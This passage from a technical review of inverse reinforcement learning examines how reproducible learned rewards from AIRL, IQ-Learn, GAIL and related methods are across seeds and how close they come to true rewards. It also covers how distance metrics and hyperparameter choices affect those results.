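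The comparison covers actions that participants didn't take, but only in states that a participant reached. Correlations fell only slightly on new states of this kind. They might fall much further in states that participants avoided, such as the middle of a busy road with a car approaching.

### Changing the seed and changing the method

In the crossing game, the rewards from two SC-AIRL runs correlated at 0.798, and those from an SC-AIRL run and a standard AIRL run correlated at 0.751. In an earlier set of runs, trained on all episodes, SC-AIRL rewards from two seeds also correlated at 0.798. Their correlation with rewards from AIRL without shaping was 0.784 at seed 42 and 0.764 at seed 123.

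Changing the method therefore seems to change the learned reward only slightly more than changing the seed does. The distance between rewards from different methods also overstates the effect of the method, because it includes the random differences between runs. Even if SC-AIRL and standard AIRL led to the same reward on average, a run of one would still differ from a run of the other.

We can use squared distances, D² = (1 − ρ)/2, to estimate how much of the difference between the methods is random. In the crossing game, the mean squared distance is 0.101 between SC-AIRL runs and 0.077 between standard AIRL runs. If the two methods had the same average reward, the mean squared distance between runs of different methods should be about halfway between these values, at 0.089, but it is 0.125. About 70% of the apparent difference between the methods would therefore exist even if they had the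 same average reward.

In the highway game, the same calculation predicts 0.074 from random differences alone, and the measured value is 0.072, so there is no sign that the method affected the average reward. The calculation assumes that giving two methods the same seed doesn't make their rewards more alike. If it does, for example because the reward networks start from the same weights, these figures understate the method's effect. In the crossing game, the seed did not fix the order of the episodes, so even two runs of one method with the same seed would differ.

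The methods still differ in the crossing game. Averaged over seeds, the correlation between methods was lower than the correlation between SC-AIRL runs for 46 of the 52 participants, and lower than the correlation between standard AIRL runs for all 52. One run per method would not have been enough to tell how much of the gap came from chance.

In one comparison, changing the planning depths affected the learned rewards less than changing the seed. Kim and colleagues retrained SC-AIRL for the crossing game with planning depths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps. At seed 42, the new rewards correlated with the old ones at 0.84 on average, compared with 0.798 between two seeds under the old settings. The old and new runs used the same seed, so shared starting weights may explain part of their correlation.

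*Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies on two different rewards, with three seeds each, and measured how strongly a certain input affected their behaviour. The effect ranged from −0.070 to 0.110 under one reward and from 0.063 to 0.110 under the other. It varied more between seeds than between rewards, and under the first reward its sign depended on the seed. The study didn't measure how much learned rewards vary, but a comparison of learned rewards based on one run could also mistake variation between seeds for a real difference.

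### Stable behaviour, less stable rewards

The models' behaviour changed very little between seeds. On new episodes of the crossing game, SC-AIRL's most probable action matched the participant's action in 64.3% to 65.1% of cases, depending on the seed. For standard AIRL, the range was 54.4% to 55.3%. In the highway game, SC-AIRL's accuracy stayed between 71.5% and 72.0%.

Each accuracy is an average over all participants, whereas the reward correlations compare two models of the same person. The average could stay the same while one person's model got better and another's got worse, so the figures don't quite show that the rewards varied while the behaviour stayed the same. A fair comparison would also measure how often two runs choose the same action for the same participant.

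Other measures of fit were less stable. The negative log-likelihood heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to the action a participant took. In the crossing game, it ranged from 14.9 to 16.8 for standard AIRL, but only from 1.55 to 1.59 for SC-AIRL. Yet standard AIRL's rewards agreed better between seeds in this game than SC-AIRL's, so a method that predicts behaviour better and more consistently doesn't necessarily learn a more reproducible reward.

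The broad pattern was the same in every run. Kim and colleagues divided the states of the crossing game into ten groups, according to whether the player was on a road and how close the nearest car was. In all ten groups, the average reward was higher for moving up than for waiting, for both methods and all three seeds. Participants waited more often than they moved up in six of the groups. A correlation of 0.8 seems high enough to describe the reward broadly, but not to trust its value for a particular action in a particular state.

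Besides the learned reward, Kim and colleagues gave these policies a fixed reward at the end of some episodes, such as a penalty for a collision. The fixed reward was the same in every run and may have helped to keep the behaviour similar.

### How little direct evidence there is

Language models provide a less direct comparison. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, started with language models that they had trained to avoid toxic text and tried to recover the reward behind that training. They used the trained model's outputs as demonstrations and the original model's toxic outputs as examples of worse behaviour. Their learned reward for a text is

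R(o) = w·h(o) + b,

where h(o) is a list of numbers with which the language model represents the text o, and training sets the weights w and the constant b.

Eight of their reward models had F1 scores above 0.80, so all eight were fairly good at separating toxic from non-toxic text, but they assigned rewards of different sizes. (The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds.) Different sizes alone are weak evidence of different rewards. The training loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two texts, so adding a constant b to every reward doesn't change it. The loss also keeps falling as the difference grows, so it doesn't fix the scale. Correlating the models' scores for the same texts would show whether they differed in more than offset and scale.

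The direct numerical evidence comes mainly from the two games, apart from a tabular experiment with six initialisations that a later section covers. The games involve nearly a hundred people, but no more than three runs per person and method. All the methods are versions of AIRL, and their reward networks have only eight hidden units. Larger networks, which these experiments didn't test, might agree less because they can fit the same demonstrations in more ways. Comparable figures are hard to find for IRL in robotics and in research on animal behaviour.

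### What common error bars measure

Many papers on reward learning report results from several seeds, but their error bars usually don't measure how much the learned rewards vary. In their PointMaze experiment, for example, Gleave and colleagues held each reward fixed, trained policies on it with nine seeds, and averaged the returns. An error bar on this average would show how much policy training varies, and it could be computed even if the reward came from a single run.

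A learned reward can also change without a visible effect on returns. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) tracked rewards learned from preferences between pieces of behaviour in a small grid world. After 400,000 training steps, the learned rewards' EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise, but policies trained from scratch on these rewards did not appear to perform worse.

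Other error bars come from testing one trained model on several samples. *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning*, a 2024 paper, introduces an imitation method called IQ-MPC and compares its recovered reward with the true one on five trajectories from one trained model in a simulated running task. The scatter between trajectories shows where that model's reward is imprecise, but a second training run could produce a different reward on all five. Confidence intervals for EPIC that come from resampling transitions also leave out variation between training runs, because the two rewards being compared are fixed.

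*IQ-Learn* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.99 between recovered and true rewards for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. This is a single figure based on each episode's total reward, so two runs could both reach 0.99 and still distribute the reward quite differently over the steps of an episode.

Wulfe and colleagues came closer to measuring the spread. They repeated the whole process, from collecting data to learning and evaluating the reward, with five seeds. But their results are average distances from the true reward, and neither an average nor its standard error determines how far apart the runs are from each other. On the simulated robot arm, rewards learned from preferences had an average EPIC distance of 0.165 from the true reward when the transitions came from random actions. Two runs at exactly that distance from the true reward could be identical, or they could be up to 0.33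 apart.

### What an adequate report would contain

A report on the spread should give the distance between every pair of runs, because an average can hide the pattern. Suppose four runs have an average pairwise correlation of 0.6. Every pair might correlate at 0.6, or the runs might form two pairs, with identical rewards within each pair and a correlation of 0.4 between rewards from different pairs. In the second case, the runs have converged on two distinct solutions, and a fifth run would probably reach one of them.

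The matrix should cover every run, including failed runs such as those that ended with a constant reward. Keeping only the best run, such as the best of five AIRL runs, shows what the method can achieve but gives almost no information about what a single run will produce.

A reader also needs to know how the comparison was made:

- Which output of the model is the reward, and at what point in training did the researchers save it?
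- Which states and actions does the comparison cover? Results on the demonstrations and on a broader set of plausible transitions would show whether the runs agree only where they had data.
- Which distance did the researchers use, and does it remove shaping? The raw correlation is worth reporting next to it.

The choice of distance metric can change the result greatly. In a navigation task with bouncing balls, Wulfe and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a shaped version of the true reward. With transitions from random actions, the learned reward's average distance from the true reward was 0.690 according to EPIC and 0.028 according to DARD. EPIC had evaluated the network on impossible transitions. DARD, however, becomes sensitive to noise when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward. This can happen when time steps are short and the reward is smooth,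 as in some robotics tasks.

A correlation is also hard to judge without a baseline. If rewards fitted to different participants correlated at 0.8, a correlation of 0.8 between two runs for the same participant would mean that the reward had captured little about the individual. Researchers who study individual differences should therefore report both correlations.

Researchers should also check whether their main conclusions hold in each run. Kim and colleagues used SC-AIRL to estimate how far ahead each person plans and how this changes near another car. In the highway game, the estimated change correlated at only 0.20 on average between runs, although the rewards correlated at 0.873. The estimate also depends on the policies and on the network that mixes them, so it can vary between runs even when the reward is fairly reproducible.

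Confidence intervals for the average distance should come from resampling whole runs. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them, so treating the pairs as independent would make the interval too narrow.

Most of the computing time goes to training. One SC-AIRL run for one participant in the crossing game took up to 75 hours on a computing cluster. But many researchers already do several training runs to put error bars on their returns, so they would only need to save the reward networks too.

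## How close do the learned rewards come to the true one?

Runs that agree with one another may all share the same error. To check, researchers must compare the learned rewards with the true reward, which they know only in synthetic experiments where they trained the demonstrator themselves. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues made this comparison for AIRL in PointMaze, the task for which they also built the Mirage reward.

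### The PointMaze experiment

They first trained nine policies on the true reward with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm) and used the best one as the expert. Its demonstrations covered 100,000 time steps. Two versions of AIRL then learned a reward from them. The state-only version's reward network takes just the state as input, while the state-action version's also takes the action.

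For comparison, the researchers trained two more networks using the true reward. One learned by regression on the true reward of each transition. The other learned from preferences between pairs of five-step pieces of behaviour, labelled using the true reward.

They first estimated each finished reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, using transitions from random actions, the expert, and a mixture that switched between the two. They then froze the reward and trained nine policies on it from scratch, once in the original maze and once in a maze with the wall in a different place. The table gives each distance D with the corresponding correlation, ρ = 1 − 2D², in brackets. Returns are calculated with the true reward, and values closer to zero are better.

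| Reward | Random actions | Expert | Mixture | Generator policy's return | Retrained, same maze | Retrained, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 (1.00) | 0.034 (1.00) | 0.026 (1.00) | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 (0.99) | 0.100 (0.98) | 0.057 (0.99) | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| State-only AIRL | 0.572 (0.35) | 0.520 (0.46) | 0.404 (0.67) | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
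| State-action AIRL | 0.776 (−0.20) | 0.930 (−0.73) | 0.894 (−0.60) | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The AIRL rewards were five to sixteen times as far from the true reward as the preference reward was. Even the best AIRL reward, with a correlation of 0.67, accounted for only about 45% of the variance in the true reward. The state-action reward tended to be high where the true reward was low.

Fu and colleagues proved that state-only AIRL recovers the true reward plus a constant when all their theorem's conditions hold, which would give a correlation of 1. At least one condition must have failed here, but the distances don't show which.

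Network size probably does not explain why the learned rewards differ from the true one. All four reward networks had two hidden layers of 32 units, and the regression network reproduced the true reward almost perfectly.

The comparison favours regression and preferences, because these methods trained on labelled transitions from the same kind of distribution as the test data. The researchers also tuned the hyperparameters for both, but ran AIRL mostly on default settings. AIRL learned only from the demonstrations and its own generator policy's behaviour, so it had less information about what happens under random actions.

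But that can't explain the distances on the expert's transitions, which are the kind AIRL did learn from. State-action AIRL and the preference reward each had their largest distance there. One possible reason is that the expert spends most of its time near the goal, where the true reward probably varies little, so small errors in the learned reward lower the correlation more.

The sign of a correlation can change with the coverage distribution too. Gleave and colleagues also tried four distributions that they considered unsuitable, one of which confined random actions to a tiny square that didn't contain the goal. On that distribution, the correlation with the true reward was 0.38 for state-action AIRL and only 0.01 for the regression reward. A negative correlation therefore describes a reward only on the transitions sampled, and the same reward may do better on others.

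### One run out of five

Each AIRL row in the table describes a single run. The researchers trained five seeds of each version because of "the high variance of AIRL" and kept the one with the highest return under the true reward. They acknowledge that this makes AIRL look better than it is, and say they wanted to test distance measures rather than rank learning methods.

Selecting the best of five runs can have a large effect. If only 30% of runs learn to imitate the expert well, the best of five will still do so in 83% of experiments, because the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or 17%. Someone who has only real demonstrations can't select runs this way, because finding the best one requires the true reward.

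The selection may not have favoured runs with good rewards. The criterion was probably the generator policy's return, which would have favoured runs that imitated well. The two selected runs had generator returns within 0.4 of each other, but on the mixture their rewards correlated with the true reward at 0.67 and −0.60. The rejected runs could have had better or worse rewards.

The published confidence intervals measure only the error in estimating the distance, not how much the distance varies between training runs. For state-only AIRL on the mixture, the 95% interval runs from 0.402 to 0.407. It comes from estimating the distance 30 times with the same trained network and different samples of transitions. The paper lists these repetitions as "seeds", so they are easy to mistake for training runs. The estimation error was below 1% for every learned reward.

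The distance also depends on when training stops. The researchers computed distances for rewards saved during training. Regression and preference learning quickly settled at a small distance, but both versions of AIRL improved more slowly and less steadily. The researchers followed only one seed per method, so these curves don't show whether each pattern is typical of its method or due to chance.

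### Good generator policies, poor retrained policies

New policies trained on the finished rewards from the two AIRL runs earned returns of only −27.3 and −30.7, while policies trained on the true reward earned −5.19. The second AIRL figure is no better than the −30.4 for Mirage, which the researchers designed to mislead. Both runs succeeded when judged by their generator policies, which earned −5.43 and −5.05.

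Bad luck in retraining doesn't explain the gap. Both ends of the 95% interval for the mean return of the nine policies trained on the state-only reward round to −27.3, so all nine must have performed almost equally badly. The results for regression and preferences also show that PPO could solve the maze when it had a good reward.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards are reasonable on the transitions the generator policy makes, but not on the different transitions a new policy makes while it learns. This fits Fu and colleagues' observation that rewards from the end of training mostly explain behaviour close to the current policy's. The generator policy learned from a series of changing rewards and never had to learn to reach the goal from the last one alone.

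But the EPIC distances were large on the expert's transitions too, so "reasonable" can't mean close to the true reward. A reward that penalises departures from what a trained policy already does can maintain that policy's behaviour without resembling the true reward. A new policy starts far from that behaviour and needs a reward that moves it towards it.

Another possible cause is the entropy bonus, which rewards random actions and had a weight of 1.0 in AIRL but 0.01 in retraining. With the smaller bonus, a retrained policy could more consistently pursue the highest values in the learned reward, including any that were errors. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

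Scoring both policies under the learned reward would help narrow down the cause. If the retrained policy scored higher than the generator policy, the reward would favour the bad behaviour. If it scored lower, PPO would have failed to optimise the reward.

Moving the wall didn't change the results much. State-only AIRL, which Fu and colleagues designed to produce rewards that work in new environments, did slightly better in the changed maze than in the original, but its return of −22.7 was far below the −6.59 for the true reward.

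The results in the changed maze are also a reason not to measure closeness by returns. Policies trained on the preference reward earned −5.04 there, more than policies trained on the true reward. Once a reward is good enough, the return depends largely on how easily a policy can learn from that reward.

### Correlations of up to 0.99

Other methods have produced much higher figures. *IQ-Learn*, from 2021, avoids the contest between a policy and a discriminator. It trains one network to estimate Q, the value of taking an action in a state, and then calculates the reward as

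r(s,a,s′) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′),

where V is the value of a state under the learned policy. The recovered rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.99 in CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), 0.92 in LunarLander, 0.99 in Hopper, 0.86 in HalfCheetah (a two-legged running robot) and 0.67 in the video game Pong. The paper doesn't report how much these correlations vary between seeds.

*Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning*, which appeared in 2024 and at a conference in 2025, used IQ-Learn as a baseline for its own method, IQ-MPC. IQ-MPC calculates the reward in the same way but also learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan. On four simulated movement tasks, the rewards had these correlations with the true reward:

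| Task | IQ-MPC | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped Run | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Walker Run | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Hopper Hop | 0.88 | 0.49 |

The study also reports no spread between seeds for these figures, although it averaged its performance results over three seeds. IQ-Learn has a published correlation of 0.99 on one hopping robot and 0.49 on another. The 0.49 figure comes from researchers promoting a competing method, and a baseline often gets less tuning than the method it is compared with. But IQ-Learn's correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.88 within that study, so the task also seems to matter a great deal.

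Kim and colleagues' 2026 study adds no newer figure, because it had no true reward to compare with.

### Why the figures differ so much

The correlation of 0.99 for Hopper is high partly because it was calculated from the total rewards of whole episodes. In the standard version of this task, an episode ends when the robot falls over, so a robot that stays up longer usually collects more reward. Suppose three episodes last 100, 500 and 1,000 steps, and the true reward is about 3 per step. A learned reward of 0.5 at every step gives totals of 50, 250 and 500, which correlate almost perfectly with the true totals. But this learned reward contains no information about which action is better in any state.

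On the same test, GAIL's rewards had a correlation of 0.90 with the true reward on Hopper, even though a perfectly trained GAIL discriminator gives the same reward to everything. SQIL, which trains its policy with a fixed reward of 1 for demonstrations and 0 for the learner's own behaviour, reached 0.72. IQ-Learn did better than both, at 0.99, but GAIL's 0.90 is a more useful baseline than 0 for judging that result.

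The simplicity of the true reward matters for the same reason. In standard CartPole, the true reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls, so an episode's total is just its length. A correlation over single steps would be undefined, because the true reward never varies. HalfCheetah episodes normally all have the same length, and Pong gives a reward only when someone scores a point. Episode length therefore does less to raise the correlation in these two tasks, and IQ-Learn's correlations were lowest there. With only five tasks, this could be a coincidence.

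Gleave and colleagues also computed distances between episode returns in PointMaze, so the two approaches can be compared directly there. On the mixture, state-only AIRL's distance was 0.404 over single transitions and 0.240 over whole episodes. The whole-episode distance corresponds to a correlation of 0.88 between learned and true returns, yet every policy retrained on the learned reward failed.

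Correlations are sometimes lower over whole episodes than over single transitions. On the expert's episodes, the preference reward had a correlation of 0.74 with the true return, compared with 0.98 over single transitions. The expert's episodes probably had similar returns, so small errors were enough to change their order.

| Learned reward | Task | What the researchers compared | Correlation with the true reward |
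|---|---|---|---|
| State-only AIRL | PointMaze | Single transitions, shaping removed | 0.35 to 0.67 |
| State-only AIRL | PointMaze | Episode returns | 0.40 to 0.88 |
| State-action AIRL | PointMaze | Single transitions, shaping removed | −0.73 to −0.20 |
| State-action AIRL | PointMaze | Episode returns | −0.86 to −0.04 |
| IQ-Learn | Hopper | Episode totals | 0.99 |
| GAIL | Hopper | Episode totals | 0.90 |
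| SQIL | Hopper | Episode totals | 0.72 |
| IQ-Learn | Four movement tasks | Rewards as calculated | 0.49 to 0.88 |
| IQ-MPC | Four movement tasks | Rewards as calculated | 0.87 to 0.93 |

The last two rows are hard to interpret because the researchers correlated the rewards without removing shaping, which can change the correlation a little or a lot. In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues compared true rewards with shaped copies of the same rewards. On random actions, the raw correlation was 0.18 in their navigation task with bouncing balls and 0.73 for a simulated robot arm. With an expert controlling the arm, it was 0.98. IQ-Learn's reward on Hopper Hop might therefore be much closer to the true one than it looks from its correlation of 0.49.

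The choice of transitions could push the figures in the other direction. For Cheetah Run, at least, the researchers compared rewards on trajectories from the trained model, which imitates the expert. Mirage had an EPIC distance of almost zero on an expert's transitions, so a high correlation on such transitions is weak evidence of how closely the rewards match in the rest of the environment.

Even near the expert's behaviour, IQ-MPC's reward estimates varied more where the true reward was high. The researchers suggest that many equivalent rewards lead to optimal behaviour, and that the maximum-entropy objective spreads reward more evenly over the demonstrations.

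AIRL and IQ-Learn may also differ in how well they recover rewards, but these studies can't measure that difference because they used different tasks and comparisons. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that a reward will work in a different environment. According to the paper that introduced *IQ-Learn*, the rewards it recovers depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse when the environment changes.

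### Five full repetitions

Wulfe and colleagues avoided the problem of the single selected run by averaging over all five repetitions. However, their rewards came from regression and preferences, so the results don't directly measure IRL. Each pair of distances in the table lists the value for random actions first and expert actions second. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Task and learning method | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return of retrained policies |
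|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls, regression | 0.690, 0.613 | 0.028, 0.013 | 12.0 ± 0.13 |
| Bouncing balls, preferences | 0.697, 0.650 | 0.110, 0.060 | 10.8 ± 0.13 |
| Robot arm, regression | 0.182, 0.175 | 0.050, 0.184 | 82.3 ± 1.30 |
| Robot arm, preferences | 0.165, 0.170 | 0.064, 0.251 | 32.8 ± 4.99 |

For the robot arm, EPIC rated the preference reward as slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward was, but policies trained on the preference reward earned 60% less. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly in both tasks.

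The size of a DARD distance is harder to interpret than the order, because a small distance doesn't mean the same thing in every environment. On random actions, the gap between the two arm rewards was only 0.014, with a 60% loss of return. In the bouncing-balls task, the gap was 0.082, with a 10% loss.

With five repetitions, a standard error of 4.99 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 in the returns, compared with about 3 for regression on the same task. The extra variation could come from the preference rewards, the policies trained on them, or both, and returns alone aren't enough to tell which.

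To find out why EPIC did badly, Wulfe and colleagues trained another regression network on artificial transitions. They drew the action and the next state at random from the dataset, so that the network would learn sensible values for impossible transitions too. On random actions, this reduced the EPIC distance from 0.690 to 0.014 in the bouncing-balls task and from 0.182 to 0.027 for the arm. Returns hardly changed, at 11.9 and 80.4. Most of the original distance must have come from impossible transitions, which no policy would encounter.

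AIRL's large distances in PointMaze seem unlikely to have the same cause, because its reward networks there took only the state, or the state and the action. EPIC may have paired a state with an action that nobody took in that state, but the agent could have taken it. AIRL's shaping term depends on the next state, but EPIC removes that term.

The reward learned by state-action AIRL can contain shaping that depends on the maze's dynamics. EPIC doesn't remove this shaping, so the measured distances may be too large. But the shaping wouldn't change the best policy in the original maze, and policies retrained in that maze still did badly.

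DARD can't provide a reliable second check on these rewards. When Wulfe and colleagues tried it in PointMaze, it was poorly suited to the task because it is sensitive to noise.

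## Which hyperparameters and design choices matter?

Gleave and colleagues ran AIRL mostly on default settings, so poor tuning may explain part of the distance between its learned reward and the true reward in PointMaze. Most of the evidence about tuning concerns policies rather than rewards. In the largest study, from 2021, Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents but compared only the true returns of their policies, not the learned rewards. Their results are still relevant to how much learned rewards vary between runs, because many of the settings they tested directly affect the reward.

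### Half a million trained agents

In five of the ten tasks, a simulated robot has to run or walk: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d (two legs), Ant (four legs) and Humanoid. In the others, a simulated five-fingered hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and hammer tasks count twice, once with demonstrations from a trained agent and once with demonstrations from a person. The other tasks used only trained agents' demonstrations. Each task had 11 demonstration trajectories, and the researchers kept only every 20th step to make imitation harder.

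The researchers wrote one program that contained all the options and drew each setting at random. In a first sweep, they varied 57 hyperparameters in 12,083 configurations per task. They then dropped the clearly poor options and varied 43 hyperparameters in 25,334 new configurations per task. Most of their conclusions come from this second, main sweep.

They tested each policy ten times during training, for 50 episodes each time, and averaged the returns, so a configuration that learns quickly scores higher than one that reaches the same level later. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

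To judge an option, such as a particular regulariser, they took all configurations that used it and reported the 95th percentile of their scores. This is roughly the score someone would get by trying 13 of these configurations at random and keeping the best, because the chance that all 13 fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95¹³, or about half. They also checked whether the option was more common among the best 5% of configurations than in the sweep as a whole.

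Poor settings were common. On Humanoid, the final policy at the 90th percentile of the wide sweep closed only 6% of the gap between the return of random behaviour and the demonstrator's return, compared with 51% at the same percentile of the main sweep.

Judging from the numbers of agents, each random configuration ran only once per task. Averages are still reliable, since each of the eight regulariser options appears in about 3,200 configurations per task in the main sweep. But one run per configuration isn't enough to tell how much of its score came from its settings and how much from its seed.

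### What helped the policies

The sweep compared PPO with three other algorithms, including SAC (soft actor-critic). PPO learns almost entirely from data collected by the current policy (*on-policy* learning), while the other three also reuse stored data from earlier policies (*off-policy* learning).

| Choice | Best for the policy's score | Exceptions and details |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | Any of the three off-policy algorithms | PPO needed far more environment steps |
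| Observation normalisation | Depends on the task | Can help or harm a great deal |
| Discriminator's inputs | States and actions | States alone did almost as well |
| Discriminator's size | One hidden layer | Fewer units were better with human demonstrations |
| Regulariser | Spectral normalisation | Dropout, weight decay and gradient penalty came close |
| Stored policy data for the discriminator | As much as possible | |
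| AIRL's shaping term | Little effect | |
| AIRL's log π term | Leaving it out | The harm came mainly with SAC |
| Discount factor | 0.97 to 0.99 | |

Observation normalisation rescales each input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It often affected the score much more than the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm or reward formula did. A paper that compares two algorithms without reporting this setting omits a detail that could reverse the result.

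Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. A gradient penalty has a similar purpose but adds a term to the training loss instead.

The benefit of a regulariser depended strongly on the discriminator's learning rate. Without a regulariser, the best learning rate was 0.000001, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the reinforcement learning algorithm. With spectral normalisation, dropout, weight decay or a gradient penalty, the learning rate mattered much less. Orsini and colleagues suspect that very slow learning itself acts as a regulariser. An experiment that fixed the learning rate at a higher value would therefore exaggerate how much regularisers help.

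In some environments, such as Ant, regularisers also interacted strongly with observation normalisation, possibly because spectral normalisation limits how much the discriminator's output can change per unit of input. If a joint angle varies by only 0.1 radians, the output can change by about 0.1 at most. Normalising the angle stretches its range and allows a much larger change. Two runs that differ only in observation normalisation could therefore learn rewards that depend on different inputs, even if both policies imitate well.

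### One discriminator, several rewards

Even with the same discriminator, the reward depends on the formula used to calculate it from the discriminator's output, D. Orsini and colleagues compared four formulas. In the table, h stands for ln D − ln(1 − D).

| Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL: −ln(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| AIRL: ln D − ln(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
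| ln D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| FAIRL: −h·exp(h) | 0.24 | 0 | −19.78 |

The first three formulas all increase with D, but none can be converted into another by rescaling and adding a constant. With AIRL's formula, the reward rises by the same amount when D goes from 0.1 to 0.5 as when it goes from 0.5 to 0.9. With GAIL's formula, the second increase is 2.7 times as large as the first.

The choice of reward formula can change which behaviour is best. Suppose two paths connect the same two states in two steps. The discriminator outputs 0.1 and then 0.9 on the first path, and 0.5 twice on the second. Without discounting, GAIL's formula gives the first path a total reward of 2.41 and the second 1.39. The ln D formula gives them −2.41 and −1.39, so the second path scores higher. AIRL's formula gives both paths 0. Shaping can't explain the disagreement, because it adds the same amount to both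 paths.

A raw correlation would hardly show this. If the three values of D are equally common, the GAIL reward correlates at 0.97 with the AIRL reward and at 0.87 with the ln D reward. The 0.87 is only slightly higher than the correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 between seeds in Kim and colleagues' crossing game.

When the discriminator's output D is near 0.5, GAIL's reward formula is approximately 0.69 + h/2 and the ln D formula is approximately −0.69 + h/2, so both differ from AIRL's only by an added constant and a scale factor. A regulariser that keeps D near 0.5 therefore also makes the choice among these three formulas less important, except where episodes can end early.

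Unlike the others, FAIRL's reward peaks at about D = 0.27 and then falls steeply. FAIRL did much worse than the others in the wide sweep, mostly with off-policy algorithms, and the researchers dropped it from the main sweep. Capping the size of the reward helped considerably, so they suspect that the exponential term makes the rewards too large.

### When an episode can end early

In Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid and the pen task, an episode ends when the robot falls or the hand drops the pen, and many programs set all reward after that point to zero. GAIL's formula gives a positive reward for every extra step, so a robot benefits from staying upright whatever else it does. The reward for each extra step is negative under the ln D formula, so falling over quickly can be the best policy.

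The usual remedy is to add an *absorbing state*, which a finished episode enters and never leaves, to both the demonstrations and the policy's data. The discriminator can then learn a reward for having finished. Without this state, GAIL's formula did much better than the others on tasks where episodes can end early. Adding the state removed that advantage, and AIRL's formula then did best on every task with demonstrations from trained agents. Much of GAIL's apparent success therefore seems to have come from the sign of its reward.

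*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) isolated the same bias with two very small tasks. In both, an agent can alternate between two states for ten steps or leave for a third state, which ends the episode. Each step is worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two public implementations of GAIL matched the expert when steps were worth +1 and did worse than random when they were worth −1. A third implementation did the reverse.

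Early termination also affects how to measure the spread between runs. EPIC ignores constant offsets, so two rewards that differ by 1.4 on every step can be at distance 0. They lead to the same behaviour if episodes never end early. But if episodes can end early and the remaining steps count as zero, one reward may favour surviving and the other falling over. The comparison then needs to include the steps in the absorbing state, with their actual rewards, so that the two rewards no longer differ by the same amount on every step.

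### Different code for the same algorithm

The three GAIL programs are part of a larger comparison, in which Freire and colleagues gave six methods the same 500,000 time steps and 15 seeds per task. The methods were GAIL, AIRL, two maximum-entropy methods for small environments, learning from preferences, and *behavioural cloning*, which copies the demonstrator's actions by supervised learning. The researchers kept most hyperparameters at their defaults and scored policies by their returns.

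No method did best on every task. Behavioural cloning was excellent on several tasks but close to random when it had to follow a curve or sort a list of numbers. Two implementations of the same method could differ as much as two different methods. On the curve-following task, one AIRL implementation came close to the expert and another did worse than random. When the agent had to walk to a randomly placed goal, the second implementation did better than the state-action version of the first.

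Some of these failures are better evidence about the learned reward than a return usually is. In one task, the demonstrator starts at the top of a small tree and always goes right, but the learner starts in the left half, where it should go left. Methods whose reward took the action as an input gave a high reward to going right and did worse than random. The maximum-entropy methods used a reward for each state, and their score depended on the reward's random starting values, because the demonstrations contained no information about which state reachable from the learner's start was better.

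In the task where episodes can end, the preference-learning program compared equal-length pieces of behaviour without taking the ending into account. These comparisons gave no signal for changing the reward, so each agent kept its random initial reward throughout training. Some seeds still reached the expert's return, so a good return from one run doesn't prove that training changed the reward at all.

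These results come from small tasks and default settings, so tuning might remove some of the failures. But they show why a study of variation between training runs should report the implementation and its version as well as the algorithm. Otherwise, readers could mistake a difference in code for a difference between methods.

### Human demonstrations change the ranking

Orsini and colleagues also found that the best settings depended on whether the demonstrations came from trained agents or humans. In the door and hammer tasks, AIRL's formula did best with agent demonstrations and GAIL's with human ones. With human demonstrations, stronger regularisation, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates also worked better, as did hiding the actions from the discriminator.

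People behave differently from trained policies. They may pause to think before acting, so the same state is sometimes followed by a long wait and sometimes by a decisive movement. In these tasks, people also stopped when they considered the job done, while the learner's episodes always lasted exactly 200 steps. The learner can't match such demonstrations exactly, however well it is trained.

AIRL's formula may be a poor fit because its reward goes to minus infinity as D approaches 0, while GAIL's goes to 0. With a perfect discriminator, AIRL's formula makes the policy minimise a measure of difference that becomes infinite if the policy ever does something the demonstrator never does, whereas the measure for GAIL's formula stays finite. The researchers suspect that the finite penalty helps when exact imitation is impossible. However, they had human data for only two environments, and the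 difference in episode length may explain some of the reversal.

Scores are harder to interpret with human data. In the main sweep, the best final policy for the human hammer task scored 5.55, meaning it improved on a random policy 5.55 times as much as the demonstrators did. The best score for the human door task was 3.73. Some hammer demonstrations had low returns, and the researchers suspect these were failures. In the door task, people sometimes stopped before the door was fully open, although opening it fully earned the most reward.

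A policy that gets a true return several times higher than the demonstrators' is doing more than imitating them. Ranking settings by true return can therefore favour those that lead away from what the demonstrators did, which makes it the wrong criterion for someone who wants to know what the demonstrators valued.

### A better policy doesn't guarantee a better reward

The configuration with the best value for each hyperparameter omits both of AIRL's additions, the shaping term and the log π term. Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that Fu and colleagues introduced these terms to recover a transferable reward, not to speed up imitation. Someone who tuned AIRL by its policy's return might therefore remove the parts meant to make its reward transferable.

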